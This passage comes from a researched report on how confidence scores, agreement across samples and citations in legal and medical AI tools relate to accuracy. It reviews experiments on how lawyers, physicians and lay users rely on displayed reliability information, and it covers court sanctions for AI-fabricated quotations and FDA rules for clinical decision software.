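| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

On a sample of 50 questions, o1 itself was unstable on 28%, although it ran at a temperature of 1.

Claude was by far the most stable model, giving the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions, but it matched the court no more often than GPT-4o. Its overall match rate was 52.9%, so between 48% and 59% of those unanimous answers matched the court, whatever it answered on the other 53 questions. A lawyer who saw "20 out of 20" beside one of them would have learned almost nothing about which side had won.

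Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. That margin is correct only if each model's 10,000 answers are independent. Claude nearly always repeated itself, so its answers carry little more information than 500 independent ones, and its margin is closer to four points. Claude's result is therefore indistinguishable from chance, and the other two models' results are borderline.

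Asking a second model would have been falsely reassuring, because GPT-4o and Claude agreed with each other 79% of the time, far more often than either agreed with the court. They may have agreed so often because o1's summaries favoured one side or because the models had similar training.

Instability was also a weak sign of a hard question. All 500 questions had divided the judges, but only 24 drew unstable answers from all three models, compared with about 12 expected if each model's instability had been independent of the others'. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found none of the analysis unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently on different runs.

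### Questions with no settled answer

In one of the 24 questions, a rule on commercial speech was valid only if it restricted no more speech than necessary. The models upheld or struck down the rule depending on whether they found that it met this standard. Reasonable judges differ on such points, and Magesh and colleagues note that there may be no document that settles a novel question.

Calibration is hard to test when a question has no settled answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used the court's decision as the answer key. That decision binds the parties, but one of the judges who heard the case thought it was wrong, and other judges might have decided it differently. A model that sided with the dissent was therefore not necessarily wrong.

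A vendor could instead calibrate a prediction, such as the chance that an appeals court would rule for the client. Suppose two-thirds of the panels that might hear an appeal would rule for the client. A calibrated tool would display 67%, even if the model rated the client's argument slightly stronger on every run, for an agreement score of 1.0. The figure would have to be specific to a court, because federal appeals courts in different regions sometimes interpret the same statute differently.

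On an unsettled point of law, a confidence label of "high" could mean that the client will probably win or that the courts are almost certainly divided. The arguments on both sides may help a lawyer more than a label. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw's product team, told VentureBeat that Deep Research reports present both sides. If a lawyer asks whether the law protects a customer list as a trade secret, for example, the tool returns cases where courts said yes and cases where they said no.

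Many smaller questions within the same research do have settled answers, such as whether a case exists or whether a quotation appears in the opinion. Vendors can calibrate confidence on questions like these, and most of the errors that get lawyers into trouble involve them.

### What lawyers have to check

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) applied its existing model rules of conduct to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) summarises the opinion as requiring lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of a tool's benefits and risks, or help from someone who has it. They must carefully review any output they use in court, and those in charge of others must set policies and supervise. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task, according to a passage the tracker quotes from the opinion.

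California's appeal courts have set a stricter standard for court filings. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his drafts, and 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000 and wrote that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". Another California panel imposed a $7,500 sanction that December. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the panel held that the lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents, whether or not AI was involved.

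A local rule of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas requires lawyers who use generative AI to verify what it produces. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided that its existing rules were enough. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* advises people to compare the AI's descriptions with the official text of each statute, opinion and quotation.

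Lawyers have the same duty to verify when they use a professional tool. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer appealed a client's drug trafficking sentence. According to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, he had a staff member upload the court documents to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant, and generate first drafts of the briefs. He did not check the drafts adequately. The judges became suspicious when they saw the main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026).

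The briefs cited only real cases, but they included three invented quotations and misstated the holdings of two cases. A search for fake cases would have found nothing, and a citator badge does not cover quotations. The court credited the lawyer's prompt and candid response but removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Vaquill AI quotes the court's warning that the risk persists "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

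Such cases are becoming more common. Vaquill AI counted US decisions involving lawyers in a public database of AI hallucination cases and found 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. Most penalties in its own list of 19 cases went beyond a fine. The law firm Kegler Brown observes that courts agree lawyers must verify AI-generated work but differ on how severely to punish those who don't.

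### Using a grade to direct the checking

The argument for confidence labels is that checking takes time, and labels can help lawyers decide where to spend it. An article in Cybersecurity Law & Strategy compares today's models to a junior associate who delivers every memo with the same confidence, whether she spent three hours confirming a citation or vaguely remembered it, so her supervisor has to check everything equally closely.

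A good grade could save much of that effort. Suppose a lawyer using tool A from the earlier table has time to examine 100 of the 1,000 answers in depth. The lawyer would find 30 of the 60 errors by starting with the low grades, but only about six by choosing answers at random. Starting with the low grades would uncover six errors with tool B and three with tool C.

The argument against grades is that lawyers may take a high grade as permission not to check the answer. If they accepted every high-graded answer unchecked, they would let through six errors with tool A, 36 with tool B and 48 with tool C. Paxton said that its indicator would help "speed up decision making", which encourages lawyers to use it this way. Without accuracy figures for each grade, its customers could not know which of the three tools theirs resembled.

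The rules also limit how much checking a grade could replace. Because Opinion 512 ties the amount of checking to the tool and the task, a lawyer preparing an internal memo might reasonably spend less time checking a high-graded answer, provided the vendor had shown that the grades were accurate. For a court filing, however, the *Noland* standard means the lawyer must read every cited case, whatever the grade. A grade could still guide later work, such as a second search for contrary authority or a request for a colleague's opinion. That benefit depends on lawyers checking more when a grade is low without checking less when it is high. Experiments have tested how people respond to displayed confidence.

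## How users act on displayed reliability information

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), an article for physicians, describes stating overall accuracy as the most common way to tell people how reliable an AI system is. It cites an experiment with 272 people in which that figure did not improve decisions, but information about the system's performance on similar past cases did.

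In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited US adults, not physicians, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each case, participants read a table of a person's age, job, education and working hours, then decided whether that person earned more or less than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they did 40 that counted towards a bonus, and they learned after each one whether they had been right.

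The AI was a random forest, an older kind of model in which many decision trees vote, and it was right on 32 of the 40 cases. One group worked without it. The others saw its answer, either alone or with one kind of reliability information. To calculate accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a separate decision tree to predict the forest's mistakes. This tree sorted the people in the cases into groups, and the display showed the share of each person's group that the AI had judged correctly.

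| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer alone | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. They also scored slightly above the 80% that someone would get by copying the AI every time. Gurney and colleagues credit only the similar-case figure in their abstract, but the ordinary confidence score did at least as well. The advantage over the group shown only the AI's answer is less certain. It was 3.5 points for the confidence score and 2.5 for the similar-case figure, and with about 55 people in each group, a difference of up to about 3.4 points could be chance.

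### Confident errors

The original results do not support Gurney and colleagues' further claim that the similar-case figure was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight mistakes so that four came with low reliability figures and four with high ones. The table shows the odds that participants followed the AI, divided by the odds in the group that saw only its answer. A value above 1 means they followed it more often than that group did.

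| The AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Confidence score | Accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Wrong, with a low case figure | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Wrong, with a high case figure | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Both case-level figures made participants more likely to follow the AI's confident errors. The similar-case figure had a smaller effect than the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants sensibly trusted the AI more when either figure was high and less when it was low, but this misled them whenever the figure was misleading.

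The value of such a display therefore depends on what share of a system's errors have high scores. This experiment was designed so that half did. In Ding's audit, most of GPT-4.1's errors on hard science questions had high agreement scores, so displaying the raw score would probably have made those errors more convincing.

Participants who saw the case-level figures did not report understanding the AI any better. Gurney and colleagues take this to mean people learn how far to trust a system through experience with it, not explanation. If so, the immediate feedback may have mattered a great deal. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and a lawyer whose memo is never challenged may not find out it was wrong.

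### Clinicians and high confidence

Results from clinicians are scarcer, and most concern older image classifiers, which sort scans into fixed categories and don't write text. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested a classifier that was 81% accurate on breast ultrasound images. The participants were 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, who classified the images as healthy, benign or malignant.

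The clinicians worked through five sets of ten images, always in the same order. They had no help with the first set and saw the AI's diagnosis with the second. The third added a probability for each of the three diagnoses, the fourth the suspected location of the tumour, and the fifth areas of high and low confidence within the image. The researchers treated a highest probability of 90% or more as high confidence and compared the results with those for AI suggestions shown without a probability.

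When the displayed confidence was low, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to make a diagnosis. Trust and agreement each fell by less than 0.2 points on five-point scales. When the displayed confidence was high, trust and agreement did not change significantly, but accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. Rezaeian and colleagues attribute this fall to over-reliance, but they did not analyse right and wrong AI suggestions separately, so they cannot show that clinicians followed more wrong advice.

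The accuracy figures also look odd because the 1.5-point fall with high confidence is statistically significant but the 8.7-point fall with low confidence is not, even though both come from the same 28 clinicians. One of the figures may be a misprint. The order of the sets was fixed, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the results.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 experiments and observational studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Only two tested the effect of showing the AI's certainty. In one, showing it improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain, possibly because they stopped questioning it. The warning about high certainty often quoted from reviews like this one is therefore based on very little evidence.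 In the other study, only experts benefited from an explanation when the AI was uncertain.

Inexperienced clinicians may be most at risk from wrong AI suggestions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians reviewed children's records, some with a tool that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested whether the child had autism. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had finished their training were right 67% of the time and trainees were never right, but these figures cover only ten decisions. The tool gave no probability for its suggestion, so the study shows how large a problem a reliability display would have to solve but doesn't test whether one would help. The clinicians' confidence was high whether the tool was right or wrong, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed the mistakes.

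### Marking the whole answer or its parts

A written answer can be right about the diagnosis and wrong about the dose, so a single confidence figure for the whole answer may not show which part is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether marking uncertainty on smaller parts of an answer helps. The study gave 192 people, all with degrees but none in medical jobs, eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong.

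One group saw no uncertainty information and another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a fourth saw the text with uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
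|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading the words made participants agree with the AI significantly more often overall, and they accepted more of both its right and wrong answers. This may be because unshaded words look verified, although the lack of shading only means that the model found them easy to predict.

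Participants who saw the step-by-step diagram accepted no more answers than the group without any marks, but they checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without looking elsewhere. Even a clear display is bad for lawyers if it discourages them from opening the cited cases, which they have to read anyway.

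The experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the score, because the shading came from token probabilities while the other two displays used confidence scores that the model generated as text. The researchers also did not correct the scores, including high scores on wrong answers, so more accurate scores might have led to better decisions.

People may still prefer the detailed version. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that participants preferred and trusted answers in which every phrase was coloured by its factual reliability, and that they found those answers easier to check. A vendor that chose its display by customer preference could pick one that makes customers accept more errors. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cites a paper by Ojewale and colleagues about an experiment on visual cues, with a title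 that begins "More is not better".

The experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared highlighting uncertain text with two other ways of changing how much people relied on a language model. Highlighting had the least effect of the three and worsened people's opinion of the system.

### Words, numbers and reasons

A system can also express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Villavicencio and colleagues report that people relied less on the model when it was wrong, and that an impersonal hedge ("there is an uncertainty") was less effective.

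A hedge can help only if the system reserves it for doubtful answers. If every answer opened with one, readers would either discount all the answers or learn to skip the phrase. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording reflected the model's confidence (reported by UC Irvine, 2025).

Showing users numerical reliability information has had modest effects. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people made predictions from public data such as census and credit records. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy, and also seeing its uncertainty raised it slightly more, though the added gain was barely statistically significant. Confidence scores also produced a small gain in the income experiment.

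None of these experiments gave one group a phrase and another group the equivalent number for the same answers, so they do not show which is better. A number has a practical advantage because a hospital can test it against the share of answers that were right. To test "fairly sure" the same way, someone would first have to decide what accuracy the phrase stands for.

Reasons can help more than either, at least on some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, saw ChatGPT-5's answers to ten questions, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on six. In the table, a corrected answer is one where the participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

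| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. They corrected slightly more of its errors than people who saw only the answer, but they also rejected more of its right answers (45%). Only people who read the AI's own explanation were more accurate than the AI, and even they left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

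On visual puzzles, by contrast, Cohen and colleagues found that adding information to the AI's answer did not work significantly better than showing the answer alone. People who read an AI explanation corrected 16% of the AI's errors and those who saw probabilities corrected 38%, but with 20 people in each group, the difference was not quite significant. In a separate test with the same kind of puzzle, explanations made participants more confident but not more accurate. UC Irvine reports that participants also had more confidence in longer explanations, even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate.

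An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find a flaw in the AI's logic. In legal research, a lawyer can see that an argument does not follow from the cases it cites, but cannot tell from the argument alone that the deciding case is missing. In both experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the AI was also wrong far more often than a vendor would tolerate, which gave participants more errors to catch than most professionals would encounter in a day.

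### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence figure can mislead a professional who combines it wrongly with other evidence. A radiologist, for example, has usually looked at the same scan and so has already used much of the information behind the AI's prediction.

Suppose 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. Multiplying the odds by nine gives 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. The AI then flags pneumonia, and its flags are also nine times as common in patients with the disease. If the flag were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

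But the AI may have flagged the scan because of the same shadow. Suppose that, among patients with such a shadow, it flags 90% of those with pneumonia and 60% of those without. The flag then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), which raises the probability from 50% to 60%. A radiologist who concluded 90% would have counted the shadow twice.

In one experiment, 227 professional radiologists, recruited through companies that read scans remotely, diagnosed past cases with and without predictions from an older image classifier, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists treated the predictions as if they were independent of what they had seen themselves, and gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement. These two mistakes can partly cancel out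 when the AI and the radiologist agree, but when they disagree, giving the AI too little weight means that good advice goes unused.

The history helped because it was new information. A display could therefore list the information the AI did and did not receive. A physician who knows that the AI received only the scan can adjust its prediction for the patient's fever. If the AI also received notes that included the fever, this adjustment would be another double count.

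One response is to divide the cases between the AI and the radiologist instead of combining their opinions on each one. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a rule of this kind would have raised accuracy on their visual puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. They applied it afterwards to the answers of people who had seen the probabilities, so nobody has yet tested it on new participants.

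### One display worded two ways

In the invented hospital from the recalibration example, a nine-year-old has a lump in the liver, and the AI identifies it as a haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, in all 20 of its samples. The AI was right in 71% of that hospital's 300 test cases, but in only 22 of the 40 where the patient was a child and all the samples agreed.

| | First wording | Second wording |
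|---|---|---|
| Answer | Treat as haemangioma. | The AI's reading is haemangioma. |
| Reliability | Confidence: very high (20 of 20). System accuracy: 71%. | In 40 past cases in children with the same agreement, the AI was right in 22 and wrong in 18. |
| Evidence used | Not shown | The AI saw the ultrasound images and the patient's age. It did not see the history or blood tests. |

The first version gives an instruction, and in one study covered by Jackson and colleagues, clinicians agreed with an AI more often when it told them what to do than when it described its findings neutrally. More agreement is harmful here because the answer has a 45% chance of being wrong. The phrase "very high" recreates the conditions in which lay participants followed more errors and clinicians became less accurate. Stating the 71% overall accuracy would probably not correct this, since stating overall accuracy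 did not significantly improve decisions in the income experiment.

The second version should make the radiologist more cautious. In the income experiment, a low figure for similar people nearly halved the odds that participants followed a wrong answer. But the radiologist may reject some correct readings and will probably take longer, as the clinicians in the breast cancer study did when confidence was low. The extra time is worthwhile when so many readings are wrong. The count of 40 also shows how little evidence there is, which "55%" alone would not. The true rate could be from about 40% to 69%.

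The line about the evidence is meant to prevent double-counting. It is the least certain part of the design because none of these experiments tested such a line and a busy radiologist may not read it.

For an adult with the same 20 matching answers, the second version would show "right in 114 and wrong in 6". A radiologist would have good reason to accept the AI's answer, and would be more likely to accept it in the six cases where it was wrong.

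## Citations as a signal of reliability for physicians

AI tools that search the medical literature give physicians linked sources, which can act as a sign of reliability, like a confidence score. Physicians can also open a citation and compare it with the answer, which they cannot do with a score. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that US physicians ask one of these tools, OpenEvidence, more than a million questions a day.

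People may trust a cited answer without checking its citations. In an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, participants trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Physicians can also judge sources they have not seen. Feng and colleagues hid the citations from two-thirds of the physicians who compared answers in their study. These physicians still rated source quality, and they gave OpenEvidence a wider lead over three general chatbots on that measure than on any other.

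### The CORA experiment

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how physicians use citations. They built CORA, a tool that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers from the ten best passages. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

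For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone. The physician then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and marked each passage as supporting that answer or not. The researchers told physicians to judge the passages regardless of whether CORA seemed right. Finally, the physician kept or changed the original answer. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that the sources' reputations could not affect the ratings.

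Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers with citations. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one did worse. Some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the questions. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it is unclear how much the citations contributed.

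The conditions also favoured CORA. The researchers used only the 45% of the original questions for which its search software classified the evidence found as sufficient. According to the published counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so a physician who always copied its answer would have scored above the group's average.

### Two measures of reliance

Chanda and colleagues used two measures that cover only the decisions where following the AI could change the result. *Relative AI reliance* is how often physicians adopted the AI's correct advice when their own first answer was wrong, which they did in 110 of 171 decisions (64.3%). *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong, which they did in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Ideally, both would be 100%. Someone who always copied the AI would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the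 second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

The percentages are almost equal, but under-reliance cost far more right answers. Physicians passed up 61 corrections and gave up 17 right answers in the face of wrong advice. (In the other six harmful reversals, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, and the physician changed it anyway.)

Both measures depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

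| Who was right at first | Citation judged supportive? | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only CORA | Yes | 121 | 93 (76.9%) |
| Only CORA | No | 50 | 17 (34.0%) |
| Only the physician | Yes | 23 | 8 (34.8%) |
| Only the physician | No | 25 | 23 (92.0%) |

When physicians perceived support, they adopted 77% of the correct advice, compared with 34% when they did not. They also gave up their own right answer in 65% of the decisions where CORA was wrong, compared with 8% without perceived support. Perceived support therefore made physicians more willing to change their minds, whether CORA was right or wrong.

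The figures for wrong advice come from only 23 and 25 decisions, so the size of the difference between them is very uncertain. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the 95% confidence intervals (17% to 53% and 79% to 100%) do not overlap.

It is also unclear whether the citations caused the changes, because the study relied on the physicians' own judgments of support instead of assigning support at random. A physician who was unsure of the first answer might have found the passage more convincing and also been more willing to change the answer. One who knew the subject well might have read the same passage more critically and kept the first answer. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to test this, which would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no citations.

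Wrong advice can mislead physicians even when it includes no citations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which deliberate errors in ChatGPT's suggestions lowered the diagnostic scores of physicians trained in using AI.

### How much a supporting citation reveals

Physicians' judgments of citation support helped identify CORA's correct answers. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was correct 92.9% of the time when at least two of them saw a supporting citation, and 65.8% otherwise. The table gives the equivalent figures for single decisions, calculated from the study's published counts and percentages.

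| Physician's judgement | CORA right | CORA wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one citation supports the answer | 522 | 46 | 92% |
| No citation supports it | 122 | 46 | 73% |
| All decisions | 644 | 92 | 87.5% |

Half of CORA's wrong answers appeared to have support. The physician's judgement ranks right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66, about the same as the weakest result Savage and colleagues got by counting matching answers.

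Finding a citation that seems supportive raises the chance that CORA is right by less than five percentage points, while finding none lowers it by about 15. A lack of support is therefore the more useful signal, but it is a reason to check the answer further rather than reject it. When no citation seemed supportive and only one of the two was right, CORA was right in 50 of 75 decisions.

The 92% would not carry over to harder cases. With the same language model, CORA correctly answered only 62% of a set of open-ended questions that Chanda and colleagues wrote from recently published case reports. If physicians again saw support for 81% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a supported answer to one of these questions would be right about 73% of the time.

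### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

In an earlier experiment, physicians were much less willing to follow an AI. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw a simulated AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five of the images. The AI gave no reasons or sources.

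The dermatologists adopted correct advice in only 10% of the decisions where they had been wrong (139 of 1,384). They kept their own correct answer against wrong advice in 86% of cases (487 of 569). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, although copying the AI would have given 79%. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

The 10% figure is partly due to the scoring. A mark on a malignant lesion counted as right only if it was above 60. If a dermatologist moved from 20 to 58 after correct advice, the researchers counted the advice as not adopted, despite the large change. Physicians in the CORA study picked an option instead of marking a scale.

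The two studies do not establish that citations raised adoption from 10% to 64%, because they also differed in their tasks and in the AI's real or stated accuracy. A dermatologist may reasonably defer to a textbook search on an examination question but trust their own judgment when examining a lesion. Still, the CORA physicians who saw no supporting citation behaved somewhat more like Küper and colleagues' dermatologists, adopting 34% of correct advice and resisting 92% of wrong advice.

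### How a citation can share the answer's error

The system that writes an answer usually also chooses the sources it cites, so a citation is less independent as evidence than it seems. Suppose a physician asks how to treat a pregnant patient with papulopustular rosacea, which causes red bumps on the face. The search finds a guideline passage that recommends the antibiotic doxycycline for this disease, but not the passage that advises against it in pregnancy. The tool recommends doxycycline and cites the first passage. Reading the citation would not reveal this error of selective retrieval, because the passage does support the recommendation and the warning about pregnancy is missing.

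Suppose instead that the patient isn't pregnant and has the form of rosacea that causes lasting redness without bumps. The tool finds the same passage, misses that it is about the other form, and again recommends doxycycline. A physician who reads the passage closely could catch this misreading, but one who checks only that it is about rosacea and doxycycline would probably mark it as supportive. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. That is true of misreadings, but a passage can fully support an answer that another passage shows to be wrong.

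Chatbots often cite only some of the relevant studies. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three current chatbots questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews, which collect the studies on a medical treatment. A single response cited an average of 39% of the studies the reviewers had included. The average was 63% for ChatGPT, 37% for Claude and 17% for Gemini. A study with twice as many patients had 50% higher odds of being cited, so a chatbot might easily miss a small trial, such as one in pregnant patients.

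Repeating the prompt would only partly help a physician find missing studies. ChatGPT cited mostly the same studies each time it was given the same prompt, and a quarter of the reviewers' studies appeared in none of the 720 responses from the three chatbots. Like an agreement score, the consistency of the citations reflects how the system searches and doesn't show whether it has found everything relevant.

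The passages a search finds may be irrelevant. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had medical experts check a typical search system on 200 questions. Only 22% of the top 16 passages contained information needed for the answer, and for 31% of the questions none did. When the two models they tested, GPT-4o and a small Llama model, cited retrieved passages, fewer than half of those passages were relevant. In the Llama model, 94% of statements with a relevant citation were true, compared with 85% of those with an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o the figures were 97% and 95%, so the relevance of its citations was a very weak indicator of whether a statement was true.

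Tests have also found that cited sources often don't support the statements attached to them. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the cited source. Legal research tools have likewise cited real cases that don't support their statements.

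A model can also produce an answer first and attach a source afterwards, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls post-rationalisation. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a document that says so, or one about Berlin's nightlife that merely contains the word "Berlin". The first citation is correct, but the model did not get its answer from that document.

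In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for this by copying four words of a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asking the question again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. On three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, the citation moved to the altered passage for between 9% and 15% of cited sentences. Three versions of the model that developers had trained to search and answer correctly did no better.

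Whether a source supports the answer matters more to a physician than whether the model used that source. But a model that searches for text resembling its answer may find some even when the answer is wrong.

### Checking the source independently

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A working link shows that the source exists. Reading the passage can show whether it supports the claim, and would catch the mistake about the form of rosacea. Checking whether the source is adequate for the user may take a new search, because the original one may have missed the exception for pregnancy.

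*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) includes instructions for a check of this kind. A model receives a single medical claim and writes new searches that could confirm or refute it. The searches cover the claim's numbers, the guideline or drug label that should contain it, and the drugs or diseases it names. A model then compares the claim with the search results. It may not fill gaps from its own knowledge, and it must return "not supported" if the results do not address the claim.

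The new search makes the check less dependent on the passages behind the original answer, but the result still depends on the claim's wording. The instructions forbid adding facts that aren't in the claim, so "Doxycycline treats papulopustular rosacea" would pass without the search considering the patient's pregnancy. If the claim were "Doxycycline is suitable for a pregnant patient with papulopustular rosacea", it would probably fail. If the same model writes the answer and judges the evidence, it may also misread a passage the same way twice.

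Better searching can prevent some errors before anyone has to check for them. Kim, Sohn and colleagues reworded the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, which raised average accuracy over ordinary retrieval in all nine models they tested. The two strongest models still did no better than without retrieval.

Making citations easier to open does not ensure that physicians read them critically. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), thirty urologists rated the sources of a chatbot with in-line references and text previews as verifiable 84% of the time, against 35% for ChatGPT. That chatbot also gave more correct recommendations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the references. Physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking a model's references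 gave them a sense of security. The CORA physicians had to judge every passage before continuing, but they still saw support for half of the wrong answers.

Chanda and colleagues suggest that tools should warn when a search has found little, show whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject, and require a check before a physician changes an answer. That check could include a search for evidence supporting the physician's first answer. CORA's citations supported only its own choice, including in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and CORA wrong.

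## What US and EU rules require systems to tell professional users

The physicians who used CORA could read the passages behind each answer before deciding. Under US law, some medical software can be sold without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, only if it gives users a similar opportunity. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last revised on 29 January, is the main guidance on how the agency applies this condition. The FDA recommends telling physicians about a tool's inputs, methods and validation, but does not ask for a confidence figure with each answer.

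### Which software escapes FDA review

Congress set four criteria in 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG or a genetic sequence.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional. Tools for patients do not qualify.
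4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the result as two "buckets", one for software the FDA regulates as a device and one for software it does not. Missing a criterion puts a product in the first bucket but does not make it illegal. The guidance is not binding, so suppliers can use a different approach to the fourth criterion as long as physicians can review the basis for the software's recommendations.

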